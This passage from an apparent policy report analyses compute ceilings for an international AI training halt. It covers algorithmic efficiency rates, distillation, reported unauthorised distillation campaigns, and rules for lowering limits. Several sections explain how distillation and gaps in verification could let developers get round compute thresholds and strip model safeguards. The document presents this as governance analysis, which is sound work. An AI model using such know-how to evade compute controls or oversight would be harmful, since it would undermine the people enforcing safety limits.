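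| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 14 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Runs of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 to 5 | 4 to 9 |

The higher estimates apply when frontier runs keep growing and smaller developers learn from the results. A cap would end that growth, so an r between 2 and 5 seems a better guide than 10 or 60 for planning a ceiling. At those rates, developers could match Grok 4's capability within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after roughly four to nine years, or somewhat sooner if GPT-5 is the fairer starting point.

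### Post-training and research under a cap

Post-training could shorten that time, but developers publish too little about the compute they use for any study to establish a reliable trend. Besides the roughly tenfold saving from the first reasoning models, Epoch AI lists earlier post-training techniques that often each improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more compute would. Another tenfold improvement would bring every date in the formula forward by 2.1 years at r = 3, or 1.4 years at r = 5.

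Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning for reasoning depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes. That would help a ceiling stay effective if it were low enough to keep base models weak. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would benefit little, because anyone can download base models trained with far more compute.

A ceiling would also change which methods researchers look for. Frontier companies want methods that work in their largest runs, and they drop many that don't. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has no use for these ideas, but under a ceiling some of them would be the most valuable available, and researchers could return to them. Ho doubts that large gains without extra compute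 are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already. His argument is weaker when applied to methods that only help small runs, because the best-funded researchers have had little reason to pursue them.

AI systems could speed up the search for better algorithms and data. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would begin to accelerate on its own, with no growth in compute or staff, if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* notes that data work may be especially easy to automate, because an AI agent can train small models on different selections of text and keep the one that gives the best results. At 10¹⁹ FLOP each, 100,000 of these test runs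 would use as much compute as a single run at the ceiling.

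## How much capability can distillation bring below the limit?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on answers generated by its R1 model, using about 1/5,000 of the compute that went into R1. The student scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. The compute saving is much smaller across a broad range of tasks, and Epoch AI guesses that it is several-fold.

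### Ways to learn from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pretraining, it learns only which token came next in the text. In the original form of distillation, the student instead learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. After the words "the patient has a high", a teacher might give "fever" 50%, "temperature" 30% and "risk" 5%, so the student also learns which other words would have made sense. This requires the teacher's parameters or a service that reports its probabilities. Anyone can get the probabilities from an open-weight model, but companies with closed models rarely reveal them in full.

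A developer can also have the teacher answer questions, then fine-tune the student on the text it produces. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most people now call this distillation, although it doesn't fit the original definition. This method requires only ordinary access to a chatbot. The most useful text is the teacher's reasoning, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Companies therefore try to hide the reasoning, and Anthropic shows users only a summary of it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

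A third method uses the teacher as a grader. The teacher only scores the student's own answers, and the student learns from those scores by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way, to grade answers against a written rubric. A student trained by a grader can learn good answers that the teacher would not have written, as long as the teacher scores them highly.

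Developers can combine these methods. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that frontier model developers widely use distillation in post-training, including self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

### DistilBERT and the students of R1

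DistilBERT, a 2019 compression of Google's language model BERT, is the best-known early result. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, and treats this as a thirty- to fortyfold reduction in training compute. That overstates the reduction, because DistilBERT's developers built it from half of BERT's layers, which were already trained.

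DeepSeek's students also had a head start, because DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI says the students were trained on R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, so anyone with access to R1's written reasoning could have done the same. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the teacher and four students on AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

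| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which is harder. Its GPQA score overstates its ability, because the questions have four options and random guessing would get 25%. A facility that judged the risk of distillation from MATH alone would overestimate how much of R1's capability a very small model can retain.

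### Three totals for one student

The compute for distillation has three parts. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula that, simplified with the rule of six, becomes:

total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher. D_S is the number of tokens the student is trained on, and D_T is the number the teacher was trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher to produce outputs, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

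For the 32-billion-parameter student of R1, one pass through the data takes:

- student's training: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- teacher's outputs: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- teacher's training: about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Including the compute used to generate R1's outputs raises the total by about 40%, to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Including R1's training as well raises it to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 5,200 times the student's training alone. Several passes through the data, or many discarded answers, could triple or quadruple the totals that exclude R1's training, but both would stay below 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft starts to require approval. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would finish one pass of the student's training in about 34 hours at 40% utilisation.

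None of the three totals includes the student's own pretraining. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32-billion-parameter version comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The finished student therefore depends on two training runs above a 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, its own pretraining and the teacher's training, although the distillation run used very little compute.

The compute used to produce the teacher's outputs matters much more when a developer distils during pretraining, because the teacher has to process every token the student sees. An example would be a team training an 8-billion-parameter student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, with Llama 3.1 405B supplying the probabilities.

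| What the operator counts | R1 teaching Qwen 32B | Llama 3.1 405B teaching a new 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Plus the teacher's outputs | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Plus the teacher's training | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |

The new student would fit under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP only if the operator didn't count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, which is 17 times the compute used to train the student. Counting it would do little about the R1 example, where generating the teacher's outputs adds almost no compute and anyone can download the result.

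### When distilling beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of. They trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, and the researchers measured how well each student predicted new text.

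Distillation beat ordinary training when a teacher already existed and the student's compute budget was modest. With enough compute, ordinary training always caught up, because a student learning from real text isn't limited by a teacher's mistakes. Larger students needed more compute to reach that point. If the team also had to train the teacher, counted that compute in the budget, and wanted only one student, ordinary training was better at every budget.

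A ceiling on the student's training favours distillation, so an applicant with 10²⁴ FLOP available would have a good reason to distil. The facility would not count the compute that someone else used years ago to train the teacher, and the ceiling would stop the student's run before ordinary training could catch up with distillation, at least if the student was large.

The student's size still limits what it can absorb. Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher helped only up to a point, after which further improvement made the student worse, an effect they call the capacity gap. The teacher's probabilities become harder to imitate as it improves, and a weak student eventually loses more from poor imitation than it gains from better guidance. The effect depends on how well each model can learn, which depends on its training data as well as its size. A developer can avoid the problem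 by choosing a weaker teacher, but then the student misses some of the strongest model's knowledge.

These results come from small models. The largest of the six main teachers took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of a 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. The study also measured text prediction, which is limited evidence of how well a student learns reasoning from written solutions. Results from R1's students suggest that transferring reasoning takes less compute than transferring general knowledge, perhaps because Qwen2.5 had already learned most of the mathematics it needed.

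### Broad ability or good test scores?

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute can keep up. It considers whether they could find better methods themselves, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. The first two approaches also help the leaders, who can hire the best researchers and read the same papers. Distillation mainly helps followers, so Epoch AI considers it their best chance.

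How much distillation helps depends on the task. Students distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. For broader ability, Epoch AI has only indirect evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

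Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. It calls some of its own evidence shoddy, and its examples measure different savings, one in tokens and another in parameters. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A follower would still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning, since a model learns to handle long tasks partly from its own mistakes.

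Other developers and researchers agree that copying has limits. Lambert thinks teacher outputs help most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and that much work remains after that first round of fine-tuning. Microsoft AI (2026) states as a design principle for its MAI-Thinking-1 model that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It says imitation is faster but produces a model that is harder to steer. This is the company's explanation of its own choice, not an experimental result.

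Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distilling a frontier model can help produce dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the student model learning general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly every task. The company gives no scores or compute figures, and it has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. If the finding is right, though, a facility could not make a distillation job safe by removing biology from the data.

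### Can a student pass its teacher?

Busbridge and colleagues found that some students predicted text better than the teachers they learned from. Under their formula, however, an infinitely capable student would match its teacher, so they expect imitation alone to produce a copy of the teacher.

Grading offers more room for improvement, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But the evidence is mixed on whether a weak grader can reliably improve a strong student. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to let a small model teach a larger one which of two chat answers was better. The copies did far better than human researchers on the test problem, but the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models.

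A student can also learn from several teachers. If one is best at mathematics and another at programming, the student may become a better all-round model than either, though the best specialist in each field is still the benchmark there. Hugging Face lists merging specialists among the current uses of distillation.

Distillation may have helped some companies stay close to the frontier, but it hasn't put any of them in front. Epoch AI finds that developers in the United States built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months and never by less than four. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The companies that trailed also had less compute, so the lag alone can't show how much distillation contributed.

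### Unauthorised distillation in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot's had over 23 million in the same period.

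OpenAI made a similar complaint at the end of September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. US security agencies have also issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies.

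Chinese commentators reject the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of research at SenseTime's industry institute, who calls distillation a widely used compression technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime is one of the seven companies Anthropic named. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself and that developers routinely distil their own models, but it objects to fraud and breach of its terms.

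These reports give the number of exchanges, but nobody has shown how much the exchanges improved the resulting models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused it of large-scale distillation, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). There is some indirect evidence from ByteDance, whose founder reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

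The exchange counts allow a rough estimate of training compute. Epoch AI, following Lambert, assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, so 10 million exchanges would give MiniMax 100 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on them would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval under MIRI's draft. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 trillion tokens and take 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times the draft's limit on post-training. Both figures are probably too high, since developers discard poor examples and long coding sessions repeat much of the same text. Still, a low limit on post-training would restrict distillation on Alibaba's scale, though a job like DeepSeek's would go unnoticed.

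It is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic reports that before releasing the model, Zhipu (Z.ai) targeted the hacking skills of another American company's top model for distillation. Ruberry writes that Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. But Mythos isn't available to the general public, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil it. If GLM-5.3 is that good, Zhipu either distilled another model of similar strength or added a good deal through its own training.

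### How laws treat a distilled model

Compute thresholds mostly do not count the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. The European Commission excludes it, and the definition in California's SB 53 does not mention distillation. A model distilled from Grok 4 could therefore stay far below both thresholds.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the final rules may treat distilled models differently.

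The clause suited a law aimed at large companies, but its $5 million condition would make it useless for a low ceiling. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times MIRI's limit, so any distillation job that fits under a 10²⁴ ceiling would fall outside the clause. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student of R1, for example, would have cost around $540.

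Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check that developers haven't used distillation to get around a compute threshold. A shared facility could ask applicants to name any model that wrote or graded their data, but it would depend on their honesty about text brought in from outside.

### After the frontier stops moving

Developers behind the frontier have benefited from a steady supply of better teacher models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If nations stopped frontier training, that supply would end. Developers could keep distilling existing models, and their students would approach the frontier as it stood when training stopped.

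Distillation would provide a one-time benefit, because repeating it would add little, while better algorithms could keep lowering the compute requirement each year. If distillation saves a factor of five, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold", a team under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could build a model that would otherwise take 5 × 10²⁴. The team's compute gap to Grok 4 would shrink from 500-fold to 100-fold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the team would match Grok 4 after 4.2 years instead of 5.7. This may overstate the effect, because some of the measured fall in training compute already comes from distillation.

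Distillation can keep adding capability without a stronger teacher. A developer can let an existing model try a problem a hundred times, check the answers, and train a student on the successful attempts. The student may then solve in one attempt what took the teacher many, and it can serve as the teacher for the next round. Like reinforcement learning, this works best where a program can check the answer.

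Spreading capability can do harm even if the frontier doesn't advance. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and doesn't fit in the memory of eight H100s, but its 32-billion-parameter student fits on one. Anthropic warns that a model's safeguards don't carry over to students that others distil from it. So even if a halt kept the strongest models from improving, many more people could end up running something close to them on hardware too small for inspectors to find. Closed models would be the easiest to protect, because their owners could restrict access before others had collected enough outputs, but it is already too late to protect open-weight models.

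## Where could the ceiling be set, and how should it change?

None of the four round-number ceilings (10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP) works by itself. The lower ones block useful science, and even the lowest allows a team to distil R1 into a smaller model. Any ceiling a facility picks will also become less effective as training methods improve.

### Four candidate ceilings

The table lists jobs from earlier sections in order of compute. It treats each project as one run and ignores any need for approval.

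| Job | Kind | Approximate FLOP | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | Adaptation | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student | Adaptation | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Science | 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
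| GraphCast | Science | 8.5 × 10²¹ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| EngGPT2 | Pretraining | 5.7 × 10²² | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Indic model, all stages | Adaptation | 7.6 × 10²² | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, reinforcement learning | Adaptation | 1 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²³ | Blocked | Borderline | Allowed | Allowed |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | Science | 2.4 × 10²³ | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
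| OLMo 2 13B | Pretraining | 4.4 × 10²³ | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | Adaptation | 6 × 10²³ | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Science | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Apertus | Pretraining | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
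| GPT-4 | Pretraining | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Composer 2.5, all of Cursor's training | Adaptation | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Grok 4 | Pretraining | 5 × 10²⁶ | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation and costs about $7,000 at the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used. That is enough for ordinary fine-tuning and for the best-known weather and protein-structure models, but not for adapting a model to a new language. A ceiling of 10²³ would allow the language projects but still block the largest ESMC model. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would allow nearly all scientific training runs, as well as the reinforcement learning that produced R1. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would also allow the largest biology models, but it would let anyone use three times DeepSeek-V3's training compute in a single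 run.

Raising or lowering the ceiling cannot fix this, because the three kinds of work overlap in how much compute they use. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took less compute than ESMC, so any single ceiling that allows the protein model also allows a job that raised an existing model to roughly o1's level. Similarly, a ceiling that allows Evo 2 also allows R1's reinforcement learning, which took about a quarter as much compute. Evo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used amounts of compute too similar for a ceiling to separate them reliably, and no ceiling can allow Apertus and block DeepSeek-V3, since Apertus used more compute.

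### How much headroom does a ceiling need?

Suppose a dangerous model would take D FLOP to train today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. If the facility reviews its ceiling every T years, the same model will take only D/rᵀ by the time of the next review. The ceiling C therefore has to start no higher than:

C = D / rᵀ

The factor rᵀ is the headroom. To illustrate the arithmetic, the last two columns of the table assume that D is 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-5.

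| Time between reviews | Headroom at r = 3 | Headroom at r = 10 | Highest ceiling at r = 3 | Highest ceiling at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 27 | 1,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 5 years | 243 | 100,000 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10²¹ |

Nobody knows the value of D. Models trained so far give only a lower bound, and only for the methods their developers used. The rule cannot produce a ceiling without a value for D, but it can show what must be true for a given ceiling to be safe. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a review conference every three years. If the limit stayed fixed between conferences, it would be safe only if training a dangerous model today takes at least 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at r = 3, slightly more than GPT-4 took. At r = 10, it would have to take at least 10²⁷ FLOP, twice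 Grok 4's compute. Their draft allows changes between conferences, so T could be shorter in practice.

Frequent reviews are the best protection against a wrong estimate of r. If a facility plans for r = 3 when r is actually 10, its ceiling will be about three times too high after one year and about 400 times too high after five.

T also has to cover more than the time between reviews. Suppose reviews come once a year, members take six months to agree on a cut, and a run that started under the old ceiling may continue for three more months. Then T is 1.75 years, and the headroom is about 7 if r = 3 and about 56 if r = 10.

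A steady rate also leaves out sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. To allow for one such advance between reviews three years apart, a facility would need headroom of 27 × 7.2, or about 190, at r = 3.

### Are the limits in MIRI's draft too low?

Critics of the draft think its limits are far too cautious. The largest cluster it leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take about 2,000 years running at 50% utilisation to match Grok 4's training. Grok 4 has caused no catastrophe, so they think the agreement could safely allow much larger clusters and runs.

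Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows what scale is dangerous and that better methods will keep making permitted runs more capable. They also want a halt that could last for decades. If the compute needed kept falling by two-thirds each year, the 2,000 years would shrink to eight years after five years and to 12 days after ten.

How much of the objection still holds depends mostly on r. Suppose Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was a safe amount with the methods of July 2025. Seventeen months later, the same capability would take about 10²⁶ FLOP at r = 3, or 2 × 10²⁵ at r = 10. With three years until the next review, the headroom rule then gives a ceiling of about 4 × 10²⁴ at r = 3 and 2 × 10²² at r = 10. MIRI's 10²⁴ falls between the two.

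So a critic who believes r is about 3 has a fair argument for a ceiling four times higher, which would allow Evo 2 and DeepSeek-V3. The argument may be stronger than it appears from these figures, because developers have released more capable models since Grok 4 without publishing their training compute. It fails for anyone who believes r is near 10, or who doubts that an agreement could reverse a mistake.

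### Rules that add to the number

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines its ceiling with a separate limit for post-training, a range of compute in which runs are monitored, exemptions, and a list of approved techniques.

A separate limit helps with jobs that are small but start from a strong base model. A facility that allowed 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and 10²³ for changes to existing ones could train the largest ESMC model and still refuse R1's reinforcement learning. But the lower limit treats all existing models alike, even though adding 2 × 10²³ FLOP to a small protein model poses much less risk than adding the same amount to Llama 3.1 405B. An operator could reasonably apply the lower limit only to base models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and apply the ordinary ceiling to the combined original and added training of weaker models. Neither version would stop someone from distilling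 R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student model.

The monitored band from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP lets reviewers consider a job's purpose and also provides evidence for revising the limits. Under the draft, the coalition's technical staff may test any model from a declared run to learn what each amount of compute can now produce. They would also watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better at an important test, since such methods raise capability without any training.

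Reviewing runs in the band would take a lot of work, because an American and a Chinese inspector must approve each one and most allocations at today's public facilities fall inside the band. If a tenth of the 2,334 projects EuroHPC has supported each proposed one such run, the inspectors would have more than 200 to examine. A facility could reduce the load by letting its own staff approve routine jobs near the bottom of the band.

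The technical body could grant exemptions by allowing a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under its supervision, or by presuming that it will approve certain runs inside the band. The second is easier to defend, because a mistake lets through at most a run that would have been eligible anyway. The head of the technical body decides which activities are safe, and either the United States or China can veto the decision.

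Weather forecasting is a good candidate for the stronger form, since a model that learns only from atmospheric records has no obvious way to learn to write software. Biology is harder because a genomics model could help someone design a pathogen, even if its training data is as narrow as GraphCast's, as Evo 2's is. An exemption should also have its own ceiling. A ceiling of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would leave room for a model with twice Evo 2's compute without giving biologists unlimited training.

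The list of approved techniques directly addresses the cause of erosion. Above 10²² FLOP, applicants could use only methods the technical body has approved. Scher and colleagues define methods broadly to include model designs, training algorithms, ways of dividing work among chips, and ways of selecting or generating data. Inspectors would check the code against the list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

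If the list slowed progress from r = 3 to r = 1.5, the headroom for a three-year review would fall from 27 to about 3.4. None of the other devices offers as large a reduction, but inspectors may struggle to achieve it. A training program can have many thousands of lines of code, and better data may not look like a new method. Scientists would also have to wait for approval of designs suited to DNA or weather data, even if those designs don't improve language models. The technical body could approve a new design for only one kind of data.

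### Why reporting thresholds rise and ceilings must fall

Existing laws use compute thresholds to identify models that deserve a regulator's attention, the purpose considered in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A fixed threshold catches more models every year. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Unless its staff grows as quickly, a regulator will want to raise the threshold so that it can concentrate on the largest models.

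Members who obey a ceiling train no models above it, but the best model they can train below it improves as training becomes more efficient, so the ceiling has to come down to offer the same protection. Better efficiency is also a reason to lower reporting thresholds, but regulators must weigh that against the extra work. A treaty should therefore not tie its ceiling to a reporting threshold in domestic law, because a legislature that raised the threshold to reduce paperwork would also loosen the ban.

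One remedy for growing workloads is to set the threshold relative to the largest run so far. In the forecast of 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

A ceiling defined relative to the largest training run makes little sense. If it followed the largest run anywhere, a country outside the agreement could raise everyone's limit by training a bigger model. If it were a tenth of the largest run inside the agreement, it would fall tenfold each time a permitted run replaced the earlier one as the reference. If it stayed at a tenth of the largest run before the agreement, it would be a fixed number, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on Grok 4's figures, which is more than was used to train GPT-4.

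### Ways to lower a ceiling

The simplest rule is a fixed number, which has precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But while a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a more capable model each year. At r = 3, a ceiling fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would, after three years, allow models as capable as those that take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train now. After five years, it would allow models that now take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

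Members could instead write the cuts into the agreement, for example by dividing the ceiling by three every year. Each cut would then not need a vote, and scientists could plan around the timetable. But the schedule would depend on an estimate of r made before the agreement begins. If progress slows because runs have stopped growing, as the evidence on scale-dependent improvements suggests it might, the schedule will block useful work for no gain. If someone discovers a much better method, the cuts will come too slowly.

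The draft allows emergency cuts to the ceiling in response to sudden discoveries. The head of the technical body can change a FLOP limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council begins with only the United States and China as members, and either country can block approval.

Scher and colleagues count the need for consensus as a strength because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure, but it also makes them equally hard to tighten. Since an unchanged ceiling in effect loosens every year, a country that wants looser limits only has to withhold its vote. The parties could correct this by letting scheduled cuts take effect unless both countries agree to suspend them, and by keeping emergency cuts in place until the technical body has tested models trained with the new method.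 Each government would then give up its veto over cuts to its own scientists' access to compute, and both might refuse.

A workable procedure would probably combine these methods. The agreement could set a modest yearly cut to the ceiling, adjust that cut based on tests of models from the monitored band, and allow emergency cuts in response to surprises. The tests are essential because only they directly measure what runs below the ceiling can now achieve.

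### A cap that rises

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends that compute limits rise over time. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 says the deal begins with a temporary halt to all new training runs, probably enforced by verifying that chips perform only inference, followed by long negotiations before training resumes. The world's stock of compute then keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, and 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (at most a doubling) a year from 2034 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that nations in the scenario hold growth to one doubling a year by trading compute allowances,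 and pause in the mid-2030s once AI outperforms the best human experts.

These limits apply to total compute, not single runs. If a per-run ceiling followed the same path from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030, it would reach about 10²⁶ by 2033 and 10²⁸ by 2040.

The argument for letting compute grow is that slow development still requires some source of capability gains, and hardware may be a safer source than software. According to Forethought, software progress is more likely than hardware progress to leak to covert projects. More compute would also let developers run very large models that reason in readable text. Without it, they might use smaller models whose reasoning people cannot follow.

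Forethought nevertheless leans towards the reverse order, holding hardware still at first and letting software improve slowly, because it worries about what would happen if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway cycle of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times faster, and a further hundredfold by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster. Companies would also have powerful methods that the deal had forbidden them to use, which a defector could apply at once. Members could add chips later if software proved hard to control, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres.

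A fixed per-run ceiling is close to Forethought's preferred plan. It stops runs from growing, while efficiency gains continue to raise capability at a rate of r. Whether the ceiling should fall therefore depends on what members want. MIRI's goal of preventing superintelligence until it is safe requires lowering it, while a group that wanted slow, supervised progress might keep the ceiling fixed and focus on keeping r low.

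*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario, objects that the plan contains no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to permit. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree. The reviewer thinks governments would hesitate to sign a deal on those terms. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even muddling through case by case would be better than no deal. The lack of a procedure is a serious weakness for a shared facility, because its operator has to give every applicant a decision and cannot refer each disputed job to heads of state.

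### What happens when the ceiling reaches the level science needs?

If members cut a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP threefold each year, it would start blocking well-known scientific models almost at once.

| Years after the start | Ceiling | Largest scientific model listed earlier that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | xTrimoPGLM (6 × 10²³) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | ESMC, 6 billion parameters (2.4 × 10²³) |
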